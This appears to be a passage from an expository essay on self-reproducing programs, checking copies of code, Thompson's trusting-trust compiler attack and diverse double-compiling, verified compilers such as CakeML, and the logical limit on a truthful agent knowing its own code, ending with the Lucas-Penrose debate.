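where c is a constant that does not depend on p or q. To see why, take the shortest program that outputs p, and add an instruction to run whatever it outputs. The result is a program that outputs q, and the added instruction has the same length for every parent.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports the stronger claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. This is false without the additive constant. Using the quine technique, we can write a program that contains the number 1 and outputs the same program with 2 in place of 1, which outputs the program with 3, and so on. Only finitely many programs have any given complexity, so complexity must increase somewhere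 in this sequence.

When each program in a line produces the next, their complexity can increase only very slowly. To reconstruct the nth program, we need only the first program and the number n, so the nth program's complexity exceeds the first's by at most about log₂ n bits, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends and a constant. For the millionth program, log₂ n is about 20. Yampolskiy cites a similar result by Matt Mahoney as a sign that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge.

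Under the bound, a parent with a complexity of a thousand bits cannot, without input, output a single child with a complexity of a million bits and stop. Each of these conditions matters. A parent that tosses a coin a million times and writes the results into its child will almost certainly produce a child with a complexity of about a million bits. Random mutations play the same role in evolution. A parent that never stops can output every possible program in turn, however complex, although picking out a particular one takes extra information. Von Neumann's unit D is also consistent with the bound, because its description was attached to the parent from the start.

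The bound also places no limit on how long the child's code is, how fast it runs, or what it can do. Yampolskiy argues informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent. This counts everything the child can do as something the parent can do, which is fair in the sense that a parent with unlimited time could always run the child's code. But the argument fails for knowledge if an agent knows only what it would list. For example, a short program can stop after outputting the code of an agent that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The child then knows infinitely many truths, while the parent knows none because it lists no sentences.

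## What makes a copy identical, and how that can be checked

A parent program and the child it outputs can match in several ways:

- They have the *same text* if their codes agree character for character.
- They have the *same behaviour* if, on every input, both give the same output or both run for ever without giving one.
- They have the *same knowledge set* if they list the same sentences, in any order.
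- They are both *correct* if everything that either of them lists is true.

If two programs run on the same interpreter and have the same text, they behave identically, and if they behave identically, they have the same knowledge set. Neither converse is true. The programs `print(4)` and `print(2+2)` behave identically but have different texts. An agent that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and an agent that lists them with every pair of neighbours swapped have the same knowledge set but different outputs.

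Whether a copy is identical is a separate question from whether it is correct. An agent that lists only 0 = 1 can have a child with the same text, behaviour and knowledge set, and both are wrong. An agent that lists only 1 + 1 = 2 and an agent that lists only 2 + 2 = 4 are both correct, although they have no sentence in common. However, if two agents have the same knowledge set, either both are truthful or neither is. This holds even for a sentence K(φ), which is about the list of the agent that lists it, because if the lists are the same, K(φ) is true of both agents or of neither.

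### Comparing texts and comparing behaviour

To compare two texts of n characters, a program needs at most n steps. A program can even test whether a text is its own. Jones uses the recursion theorem to get a "self-recognising" program, which outputs 1 if its input is its own code and 0 if it is anything else. A small change to the Python quine produces one:

```
c='c=%r;print(int(input()==c%%c))';print(int(input()==c%c))
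```

The program reads a line of input, reconstructs its own code as `c%c`, and compares the two.

No program can do the same for behaviour. Suppose there were a program that took any two codes and always told us correctly whether they behave identically. Take any program M that needs no input, and consider these two programs:

```
read x; output 0
```

```
read x; simulate M for x steps; if M has halted, output 1, else output 0
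```

One program outputs 0 on every input. A second program, given input n, runs a program M for up to n steps and outputs 1 if M halts within those steps and 0 otherwise. Both programs always halt. They behave identically if and only if M runs for ever, because if M halts after t steps, the second program outputs 1 on input t and every larger input. Anyone could write the second program mechanically from the code of M, so a general test of whether two programs behave identically would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

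Testing inputs doesn't help much. If the two programs agree on the first million inputs, we know that M does not halt within a million steps, but it may halt on the next step. If two programs always give answers, testing will eventually find any difference between them, but if there is no difference, the testing never ends.

A similar construction works for knowledge sets. Suppose an agent lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic while simulating M, and adds 0 = 1 to its list if M ever halts. This agent is truthful if and only if M runs forever, and the same condition determines whether it has the same knowledge set as an agent that lists only the theorems. So no program can decide in general whether an agent is truthful or whether two agents have the same knowledge set. Even if two knowledge sets differ, comparing the lists may never reveal it, because a sentence missing from one list might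 still appear later.

These are all cases of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953:

> **Rice's theorem.** Let P be a property that depends only on which function a program computes. If some programs have P and others lack it, no program can decide, for every code it is given, whether the program with that code has P.

The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose that a program D decides P, that program a has P, and that program b lacks it. Let e be a program that, on input y, first runs D on e's own code. If D answers that e has P, e then runs b on y, so it computes the same function as b and lacks P. If D answers that e lacks P, e runs a on y, so it computes the same function as a and has P. D is wrong about e in either case. The same argument works for properties of the set that a program lists, such as containing only true sentences.

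Rice's theorem says that no single method can correctly answer, for every program, a given nontrivial question about what the program does. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. For example, anyone who knows how Python treats comments can prove that adding one to a program will not change what the program does. The theorem also does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length.

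An exact copy is much easier to verify than an arbitrary child. Proving that an unfamiliar program behaves like its parent may take great ingenuity, but a copy can be checked by comparing its text with the parent's, provided that the same interpreter runs both. For example, `print(3/2)` prints 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3. Outputs can also depend on things that are in neither the text nor the input. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a dissertation on checking compilers, gives random numbers and the timing of parallel threads as examples. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) mentions a report that some versions of a Java compiler produced different output depending on where the computer happened to put their data in memory.

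A matching text is no evidence that the program is correct, because the copy repeats every mistake in the original. Comparing a parent's answers with its copy's therefore can't reveal those mistakes. Comparing separately written programs is better, though not perfect. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it than if their errors had been independent. This may be because some parts of a specification are hard for everybody.

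### A child that differs from its parent and passes the check

A program can also compare its child with the wrong thing. Add a comment to the end of the Python quine, outside the stored text:

```
c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c) # the original
```

The comment is missing from the child, as the added # was earlier, and the child reproduces exactly from then on.

Suppose the parent checks its child before releasing it. The parent fills its stored text, `c`, with itself to reconstruct what it takes to be its own code, then compares the result with the child. The two must match in every character because the parent made the child the same way, so the check compares `c%c` with `c%c`. The comment in the parent's file is not in `c`, so nothing computed from `c` alone can show that the child lacks it. Finding the difference requires comparing the child with the parent's actual file.

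The self-recognising program goes wrong in the same way if we add a # at the end. It then prints 0 when given its own text and 1 when given the text of the version without the #, although that is a different program.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gives a C program and notes that a purist will object because it does not quite reproduce itself, though its output does. The two differ because most of the stored characters appear as quoted symbols in the original, while all of them appear as decimal numbers in the output. The program also has a comment, which appears in every generation because it is in the part of the program that the stored text describes. Thompson points out that a program can carry any amount of such extra material.

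### "Program e outputs e" and "I am program e"

If program e is a quine, running it until it stops produces a record that proves it outputs e, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce this proof. Every agent that knows the theorems of Peano arithmetic therefore lists the sentence "program e outputs e" for every quine e, whichever program the agent itself is running.

Knowing "I am program e" requires sentences of the form "I know φ if and only if program e lists φ". Arithmetic alone does not imply these sentences. Suppose program a lists 1 + 1 = 2 and program b lists nothing. The symbol K, which stands for "I know", can be interpreted as "program a lists" or as "program b lists". Every sentence without K has the same truth value under both interpretations, but "I know that 1 + 1 = 2 if and only if program a lists it" is true under the first and false under the second. It therefore cannot follow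 from sentences without K, even from all the true ones together.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes a similar gap in human knowledge. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

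An indexical is a word such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry argues that the "I" in his belief is essential, because replacing it with a name or description would no longer explain why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Pointing at the right person is not enough either. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he might have mistaken his reflection for another shopper and thought "he is making a mess". That belief would have been true of the person he was pointing at, but he would have walked faster instead of stopping.

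*Frege on Demonstratives* (Perry, 1977) contains the closest parallel to a program reading its own code. It imagines Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford, who reads a detailed biography of himself and a full description of the library. However much he reads, he will not know who or where he is until he can say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this place is aisle five, floor six". Similarly, a computable agent can know arithmetical facts about e, even if they fully describe what program e does, without knowing that they are about itself.

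David Lewis extended the idea with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reproduces. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every fact about the world but doesn't know which of the two he is.

In Epistemic Arithmetic, K works like the word "I", since the sentence K(1 + 1 = 2) is about the list of whichever agent lists it. An agent can also be wrong about which agent it is. Perry imagines a man called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume and thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*". The thought would be true if Hume had it, but it is false when Heimson does. Similarly, program b may list all the sentences that amount to "I am program a", and some of them will be false if the two programs have different lists.

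The parallel with people has limits. Perry's argument is about explaining what people do, and an agent that only lists sentences has no other behavior to explain. Philosophers also disagree about how special these beliefs are, and Ruth Millikan called the essential indexical a myth in 1990. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry replies that many readers took him to claim that believers need something like an inner word "I", and that he meant only that an indexical can be essential to the information a speaker conveys. The result about K has a proof, so it does not depend on this dispute.

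The number e refers to a program's text, not to a particular run of it. If a parent makes an exact copy of itself, "I am program e" is true of both, so neither can tell from it whether it is the parent or the child. They are like Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is. This question cannot be expressed in Epistemic Arithmetic, where two programs with the same list count as one agent.

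### Compilers that compile themselves

Programmers face these questions in practice with compilers. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable, which the computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language that it translates, so an executable of the compiler can translate the compiler's own source code into a new executable.

GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, builds itself in stages:

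1. An existing compiler translates GCC's source code. The result is stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code into stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates it again into stage 3.

The build process then compares stages 2 and 3. Stages 1 and 2 may have quite different texts because different compilers made them, but both are translations of the same source code, so they should produce the same output from the same input. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the compiler should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". The comparison avoids the undecidable question of whether the two compilers agree on every input by testing them on one large and demanding input, their own source code.

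GCC also offers a variant that builds stage 2 without debugging information. The build process removes this information from stage 3 before comparing the two stages, to check that requesting it does not change the rest of the executable.

If the stages differ, either one of the compilers is faulty or an assumption is false, such as the assumption that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows much less, as Wheeler explains. The comparison tests only the language features that the compiler's source code uses, so a compiler that mistranslates division will pass if its own source code never divides. An error in the source code may also carry into every stage and go undetected.

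The match can even hide something that is not in the source code. Thompson begins with a harmless example. In C, `\n` stands for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source code handles it with an instruction that amounts to "on reading `\n`, return `\n`", without giving the character's numerical code. This works because the compiler that translates the source code already contains the number. To add a new symbol, `\v`, for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the number 11 into the source code, compiles it, installs the result, and then replaces the 11 with `\v`. From then on, only the executable contains the information that `\v` means 11, and each executable puts it into the next one it compiles.

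The same method can preserve an attack. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Because this change would be obvious in the compiler's source code, he added a second one, which used the technique of a quine to put both changes back whenever the compiler translated itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source code, and the resulting executable would still add them whenever it compiled the clean source. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described such an attack ten years earlier. According to Wheeler, Thompson used his version successfully on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed.

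A compiler of this kind passes the staged comparison because stages 2 and 3 both contain Thompson's additions. The additions are no longer in the source code, but they survive because the executable stores them. The comment in the quine, which nothing stores, disappears in one generation.

### Checking with an independent compiler

The comparison fails to catch the attack because both stages descend from the same corrupted compiler. Wheeler's method, *diverse double-compiling*, brings in a compiler from elsewhere. The idea goes back to a short posting by Henry Spencer in 1998. Let A be the executable under suspicion, s the source code that A supposedly came from, and T an independent compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the method is:

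1. T translates s. The result has a different text from A, but if A really corresponds to s, the two behave identically.
2. That result translates s again.
3. A trusted program compares the final executable with A, bit for bit.

A never runs during these steps, so it cannot put anything back. If A contains a hidden addition, the final executable will lack it, and the comparison will reveal the difference. If A's makers built it with a different version of the compiler, step 1 uses the source code of that version instead.

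The compiler T can be slow and can even contain attacks of its own, as long as they do not affect the translation of s. It must treat every construct in s as s requires, and the compiler that s describes must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if the final executable matches A and the assumptions hold, then A corresponds to s. He also used it to show that an uncorrupted A always matches under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that an assumption has failed.

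He also tried the method on four compilers: the small C compiler tcc, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC. The tcc test exposed an ordinary defect in how the compiler handled 8-bit values.

People use T as a check instead of using it for everything because it may lack features they need, and relying on it alone would only give attackers a new target. When both compilers are in use, an attacker has to corrupt both, as well as any other compiler that somebody adds as a check.

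The results can match and still be wrong if T and A mistranslate s in the same way. Wheeler expects this to be rare in mature compilers, which usually have to pass large test suites, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that it is more likely than it would be by chance. The method also doesn't check the source code itself, so A can correspond perfectly to s even if s contains a mistake or a visible attack.

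### A compiler with a proof

Proving that a compiler is correct is more ambitious, because the proof has to cover every program the compiler might translate. CakeML is a version of the programming language ML with such a compiler. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and used HOL4 to prove that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should, except that the machine code may stop early if it runs out of memory. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof is about one particular compiler that people designed and understood.

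The proof is about the compiler as a function, but a computer needs an executable. If an ordinary compiler translated the verified one, an error in the ordinary compiler could make the executable incorrect. *Computational Logic* (2017) describes the solution, which was to translate the compiler inside HOL4. HOL4 used logical inference to evaluate the compiler function on the compiler's own source code. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (2018), a memoir of the founder of the HOL provers, calls this an answer to a chicken-and-egg problem. The result is an executable compiler and a proof that it produces correct machine code.

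Work on the compiler has continued since its first complete version in 2014. According to *Misquoted No More* (2026), it now produces code for six kinds of processor, including those in most phones and personal computers, and an unbroken chain of proof connects a program written in HOL to its machine code. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reuses the lower half of the compiler, and much of its proof, for a new language suited to software that controls hardware devices. Others have built verified translations into CakeML from Dafny and from the language of the prover Isabelle/HOL. *Misquoted No More* points out that these proofs are about formal models of the two languages, and nobody has formally connected those models to the languages as people use them.

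CakeML's own theorem also depends on models. It connects a formal definition of the language to formal descriptions of the processors, and an error in those descriptions would not show up in the proof. Users must also trust the physical processor, the software that loads the program, and HOL4.

*Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that CakeML could not yet compile HOL4, the ML program used to prove the CakeML compiler correct, because CakeML's version of ML lacked features that HOL4 needs. The CakeML developers had written a simpler prover in CakeML, called Candle, but it used a different version of the logic and could not handle many of the techniques in the compiler's proof.

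A prover that certifies another prover must already be trustworthy, even when the two are the same program. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that if a prover has a bug, somebody may be able to use that bug to prove that the prover has none.

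## Why a truthful agent cannot know both its code and its truthfulness

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt showed that no truthful agent can know both its own code and that it is truthful, provided it knows some arithmetic and draws ordinary logical conclusions. This is called the self-knowledge limit. A truthful agent can still know either one alone. The proof is short and uses a sentence that refers to itself the way a quine does.

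### The axioms

Alexander calls a computable agent a *knowing machine* if it satisfies five axioms, for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. The agent knows every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true just because of how words like "not", "and" and "if" connect its parts. In symbols, K(φ) holds whenever φ is a tautology.
2. Its knowledge is closed under deduction: K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)).
3. It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic: K(φ) holds whenever φ is one of them.
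4. It knows that it satisfies axioms 1 to 3: K(φ) holds whenever φ is an instance of one of them.
5. It is truthful: K(φ) → φ.

The limit concerns two further assumptions:

- Knowledge of truthfulness: K(K(φ) → φ), for every φ.
- Knowledge of code: K(K(φ) ↔ φ is in W_e), for every φ and one fixed number e.

Axiom 5 is a fact about the agent that the agent may not know. If the agent knows that it is truthful, its list contains every instance of this fact, such as "if I know that there are infinitely many primes, then there are infinitely many primes". In the other assumption, "φ is in W_e" is a sentence of pure arithmetic about what program e outputs.

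### A sentence about its own absence from a list

The proof needs a sentence D that is true exactly when program e never lists D. The diagonal lemma, a standard tool in logic, provides one:

> **Diagonal lemma.** For every arithmetical formula A(x) with a gap x, there is a sentence D such that Peano arithmetic proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Here ⌜D⌝ is the number that stands for D. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* uses one operation, which fills the gap in a formula with a number. Let sub(n, m) be the number of the sentence we get by writing m in the gap of formula number n. This is mechanical editing, like building an argument into a program, and the language of arithmetic can describe it. The construction then has four steps:

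1. Let B(x) be the formula "A is true of sub(x, x)", and let k be its number.
2. Let D be B(k), the sentence "A is true of sub(k, k)".
3. To work out sub(k, k), take formula number k, which is B(x), and write k in the gap. The result is B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) = ⌜D⌝.
4. Peano arithmetic can do the calculation in step 3, so it proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The sentence D contains the number that encodes B(x) and a description of how to construct D from it, rather than a quotation of itself. A quine similarly contains a stored text and instructions for filling it in.

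Now let A(x) be "program e never outputs x". The lemma gives a sentence D for which Peano arithmetic proves

D ↔ D is not in W_e.

### The proof

Suppose a knowing machine knows that it is truthful and knows that it is program e. Three sentences about D are then true:

- (a) D ↔ D is not in W_e. This is a theorem of arithmetic.
- (b) K(D) ↔ D is in W_e. The agent knows this, and everything it knows is true.
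- (c) K(D) → D. The agent is truthful.

(a) and (b) imply that the agent knows D if and only if D is false. So if D were false, the agent would know D, and by (c) D would be true, which is a contradiction. Therefore D is true.

The agent can reason in the same way if it knows all three sentences. It knows (a) because it knows arithmetic and (b) because it knows its code. It knows (c) because it knows that it is truthful, and this is the only line of the proof that uses knowledge of truthfulness. The agent therefore concludes D, so K(D) is true. Then D is in W_e by (b), so D is false by (a). This is a contradiction, so no such agent exists.

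If the agent does not know (c), the argument shows only that D is true and that the agent never lists it. The agent still knows (a) and (b), so it knows that D is either a truth it will never list or a falsehood it will list, but it can't tell which. The contradiction requires the agent to know only the sentence "if I know D, then D is true", not that everything it knows is true.

Reinhardt's own proof doesn't need the diagonal lemma. *A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) sets it out in a few lines. Reinhardt assumed that, for any formula with a gap, the agent knows which program lists the numbers for which the agent knows the formula to be true. Let e be the program for the formula "x is not in W_x". Writing e in the gap gives the sentence "e is not in W_e". The agent knows this sentence if and only if e is in W_e, that is, if and only if the sentence is false. The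 rest of the proof is the same.

Older versions of the result often state only that a machine cannot know its own code. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's axioms implicitly included knowledge of truthfulness, because the axiom that the agent knows the other axioms also covered truthfulness. Many systems of logic include it through the *rule of necessitation*, under which the agent knows whatever follows from the theory. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2023) explains that if K(φ) → φ is an axiom, the rule immediately gives K(K(φ) → φ). Studying truthfulness and knowledge of truthfulness separately requires giving up that rule.

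### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The limit is closely related to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0. Under this theorem, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. The same holds for every stronger theory whose theorems a program can list.

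Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof carries out part of the first incompleteness theorem inside the theory itself. Let T be a theory, let program e list its theorems, and let D be the sentence above. If T proved D, program e would list D at some step. Arithmetic can verify that step, so T would also prove that D is in W_e, which amounts to "not D", and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove D. T can carry out this argument too, so it proves "if T is consistent, then D". A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then prove D. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* has since formalized this part of logic so that a computer can check it.

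The 2026 work states the theorems for any notion of provability that meets a few conditions, so the checked proofs do not depend on one theory.

An agent that knows it is truthful knows the sentence "if I know that 0 ≠ 0, then 0 ≠ 0". It also knows that 0 = 0, so it knows that it does not know 0 ≠ 0, which means it knows that its own list is consistent. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, because the sentence contains K and is not a sentence of arithmetic. But if the agent also knows that it is program e, it can replace "I know" with "program e lists" and conclude that program e never lists 0 ≠ 0. That is an arithmetical statement of its own consistency, which it cannot know by Gödel's theorem. This second argument needs one more axiom, that the agent knows what it knows, or K(φ) → K(K(φ)). Its result is stronger, because it shows that an agent that knows its code cannot even know that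 it is consistent, let alone truthful.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes the usual reading that a theory cannot verify its own consistency. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each number n separately, that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Artemov describes a procedure that writes out this proof for any given n. It finds the most complex formula in the derivation that n encodes, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and checks that every line is true by that definition and that 0 = 1 is not. Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure always works. Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the single sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction", because each level of complexity needs its own definition of truth.

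Artemov argues that the separate statements are what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by consistency, and that his own result removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI. The limit on self-knowledge still holds, because its proof uses the single sentence K(D) → D, in which K(D) covers the agent's whole endless list. An agent may know, for each step n, that program e has listed no falsehood by step n, yet not know that e never will. Artemov also concedes that the formal result is not enough by itself. A trivial procedure could check whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if so, use the contradiction to prove whatever was needed. Peano arithmetic also proves that this procedure always works, so Artemov relies on the informal argument behind his own procedure to distinguish the two.

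### An agent that knows it is truthful

An agent can have either kind of self-knowledge without the other. To show that an agent can know its own truthfulness, Alexander simplifies a construction by Timothy Carlson, who had simplified one by Stewart Shapiro. Let Σ be the five axioms together with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and let the agent list everything that follows from Σ. A program can do this, just as a program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Since axiom 5 is part of Σ, the agent lists K(φ) → φ for every φ, so it claims to be truthful.

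We still have to show that the claim is true. This seems circular, because many sentences on the list are about the list. Alexander avoids the circularity by temporarily defining K(φ) to be true when φ both follows from Σ and is true. Whether K(φ) is true then depends only on Σ and the shorter sentence φ. Axiom 5 holds automatically, since K(φ) can't be true unless φ is. The other axioms are easy to check. Axiom 2, for example, holds because if φ → ψ and φ both follow from Σ and are true, then ψ also follows from Σ and is true. So every sentence in Σ is true, and so is everything that follows from Σ. The extra condition that φ be true therefore makes no difference, and K(φ) is true exactly when the agent lists φ, so the agent is truthful and knows that it is.

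Some program e produces this agent's list, and the agent can prove many facts about e. But the self-knowledge limit implies that the agent does not know all the sentences that identify e as its own program.

Reinhardt conjectured that such an agent could at least know that it is *some* machine, and Carlson proved this in 2000. For every formula φ(x), Carlson's agent knows that there is a program that lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows φ(x). In symbols, it knows

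∃e ∀x (K(φ(x)) ↔ x is in W_e).

The agent knows that a suitable e exists (K∃e), but the limit rules out there being a particular e that the agent knows to be the right one (∃eK).

Carlson's theorem is much harder to prove than the result about truthfulness alone. With the stricter meaning of K, it is not obvious that any program lists the sentences the agent knows, because no program can list all the true sentences. The condition "and φ is true" is redundant only if all the axioms are true, and one of those axioms now says that such a program exists. Carlson avoided this circularity by dividing knowledge into stages numbered by ordinals, so that a sentence about what the agent knows at one stage becomes known only at a later stage. He then showed that, at certain stages, moving on to the next such stage adds no knowledge about the earlier ones, which allowed him to remove the stage numbers.

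Alexander (2018), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, proved a weaker version by more elementary methods. His agent still knows that it is truthful and that it has some code, but it knows less about its own reasoning. For example, it need not know that its knowledge is closed under deduction in every case. His general result is that a truthful agent can learn of its own truthfulness and remain truthful if the rest of its knowledge is "generic", which roughly means that this knowledge stays true however much more the agent learns. This suggests why it is safer for an agent to know that it has *some* code than to know *which* code it has. Learning anything new, including that it is truthful, changes the agent's list, so "I am program e" may become false, while "I am some program" stays true as long as a program can produce the new list.

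### An agent that knows its own code

Alexander uses the recursion theorem to build an agent that knows its code. For each number n, let Σ_n be a theory containing Peano arithmetic, axioms 1 to 4 (but not axiom 5), and the sentences K(φ) ↔ φ is in W_n, along with statements that the agent knows each of these. Given n, we can mechanically write a program f(n) that lists everything that follows from Σ_n.

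For most choices of n, an agent with this list is wrong about itself. It claims to be program n, but program f(n) produces its list, and program n may produce a different one. Rogers's form of the recursion theorem gives a number e for which programs e and f(e) produce the same list. Program e then lists exactly what follows from Σ_e, the theory that identifies the agent as program e.

This agent is truthful. It knows φ if and only if φ follows from Σ_e, and φ follows from Σ_e if and only if program e lists φ, so the sentences about its code are true. The other sentences in Σ_e are also true, so everything that follows from Σ_e is true. This proves axiom 5 for the agent, although axiom 5 is not in Σ_e. The agent cannot reach the same conclusion about itself, because it would then know K(D) → D, deduce D, and no longer be truthful.

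If we add axiom 5 and the agent's knowledge of it to the theory, the recursion theorem still gives a suitable e. But the theory is now contradictory, so program e lists every sentence, including those that state the agent's code and its truthfulness. The agent is right about its code, since K(φ) and "φ is in W_e" are both true for every φ, but it is wrong about its truthfulness.

In *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, Aldini, Fano and Graziani look for a case in which Alexander's machine does know that it is truthful. They take the sentence "program e outputs 1 when given its own number", which means that e is in W_e, the set of inputs on which program e outputs 1. The machine knows that its knowing this sentence is equivalent to e being in W_e, so it also knows that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. They conclude that if a machine knows which universal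 machine it is, it also knows that it is truthful.

That conclusion is too broad, because the argument covers only one sentence. An agent trivially knows K(φ) → φ for any φ it already knows, such as 1 + 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, Alexander's machine knows K(φ) → φ only in such cases. So even if the derivation is correct, the machine knows K(φ) → φ for this sentence only because it also knows the sentence itself.

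### Whether the limit shows that minds are not machines

The theorems about knowing machines grew out of a dispute about human minds. In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), first given as a talk in 1959, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine cannot produce but that we can see to be true. The sentence is "this sentence is unprovable in the system", where the system is the one the machine embodies. Adding that sentence to the machine produces a different machine, which has another true sentence it cannot produce. Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind.

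Hilary Putnam objected that we can see that the sentence is true only if we can see that the machine is consistent. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a suitable machine can prove that too. If I am a machine, I may be unable to establish my own consistency, or I may be inconsistent. C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

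Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept any statement. He also suggested that we must assume we are consistent in order to think. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* observes that having to assume something does not make it true. Our beliefs might also contain a contradiction so deep that we never use it.

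In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that the difficulty lies in knowing the code. We need to understand a machine's program to construct the sentence it cannot prove, and we might be machines whose programs are too complex for us ever to discover. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. Their help would make the sentence easier to write down, but it wouldn't show that the program is consistent.

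In a 1951 lecture, first published in 1995, Gödel had concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve. The reasoning is that if some program listed exactly what an ideal mathematician could prove, the sentence expressing the program's consistency would be true, but the mathematician could not prove it. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not think he could prove it. In 1972 he accepted that people might discover by observation a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, but held that they could not prove that it was equivalent, or that it proved only correct theorems.

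The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995) sets out the later version. Suppose a system F captures all of Penrose's mathematical reasoning, and he knows this. He finds his most secure mathematical beliefs unassailable, so he must accept that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. By Gödel's theorem, he can then recognise the truth of a sentence that F cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption that F captures all his reasoning.

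This is the contradiction behind the self-knowledge limit, with F in place of program e. McCullough points out that either human reasoning is not computable, or it is unsound, or we cannot know both what it is and that it is sound. Penrose rejected the last possibility because he could not imagine doubting the basis of his own beliefs. McCullough considers this inability a fact about Penrose's psychology. It might mean that nobody could convince Penrose that his reasoning is computable, but it does not show that his reasoning is not computable.

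In a thought experiment by McCullough, a subject answers questions by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button, and the experimenter asks, "Will you press the 'no' button?" A truthful subject can't press "no", although "no" may be the right answer, but can still privately know what will happen. Now suppose probes in the subject's brain read the subject's beliefs directly and flash a "yes" or "no" light to match, and the question is "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject comes to believe the answer is no, the "no" light flashes and the belief is false. Thinking harder doesn't help, and reasoning from the assumption that all their beliefs are true will lead the subject to make a mistake.

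Giving up computability would not solve the problem either. McCullough considers a theory consisting of the standard axioms of set theory plus every truth of arithmetic. No program can list its theorems, but set theory can define which sentences are theorems, and that is enough for Gödel's argument. So if Penrose's reasoning were correct, it would rule out every mathematical description of the mind, including the non-computable physics that he hoped would explain it.

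Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, turns these objections into a proof that the early arguments cannot work. He grants Lucas and Penrose an extremely powerful idealised mind and writes down the assumptions they appear to make. Following Reinhardt, he distinguishes three claims:

- The mind is equivalent to some machine.
- The mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine.
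- There is a particular machine that the mind knows it is equivalent to.

Only the last claim contradicts the assumptions. Reinhardt proved that the weakest claim is consistent with them, and Carlson proved the same for the middle one. So no argument from these assumptions alone can show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner thinks people may have been misled by confusing "no machine is such that I know I am it" with "I am not a machine".

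Claiming that an idealised mind can tell whether any given system is consistent would not rescue the argument, because it assumes the conclusion. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom, which is consistent if and only if the hypothesis, still open when he wrote, is true. An idealised mind might well settle that one case, but a mind that could settle *every* such case would already be able to do something no machine can. Koellner leaves Penrose's 1994 argument to a second paper, because making it precise requires a more delicate theory of truth.

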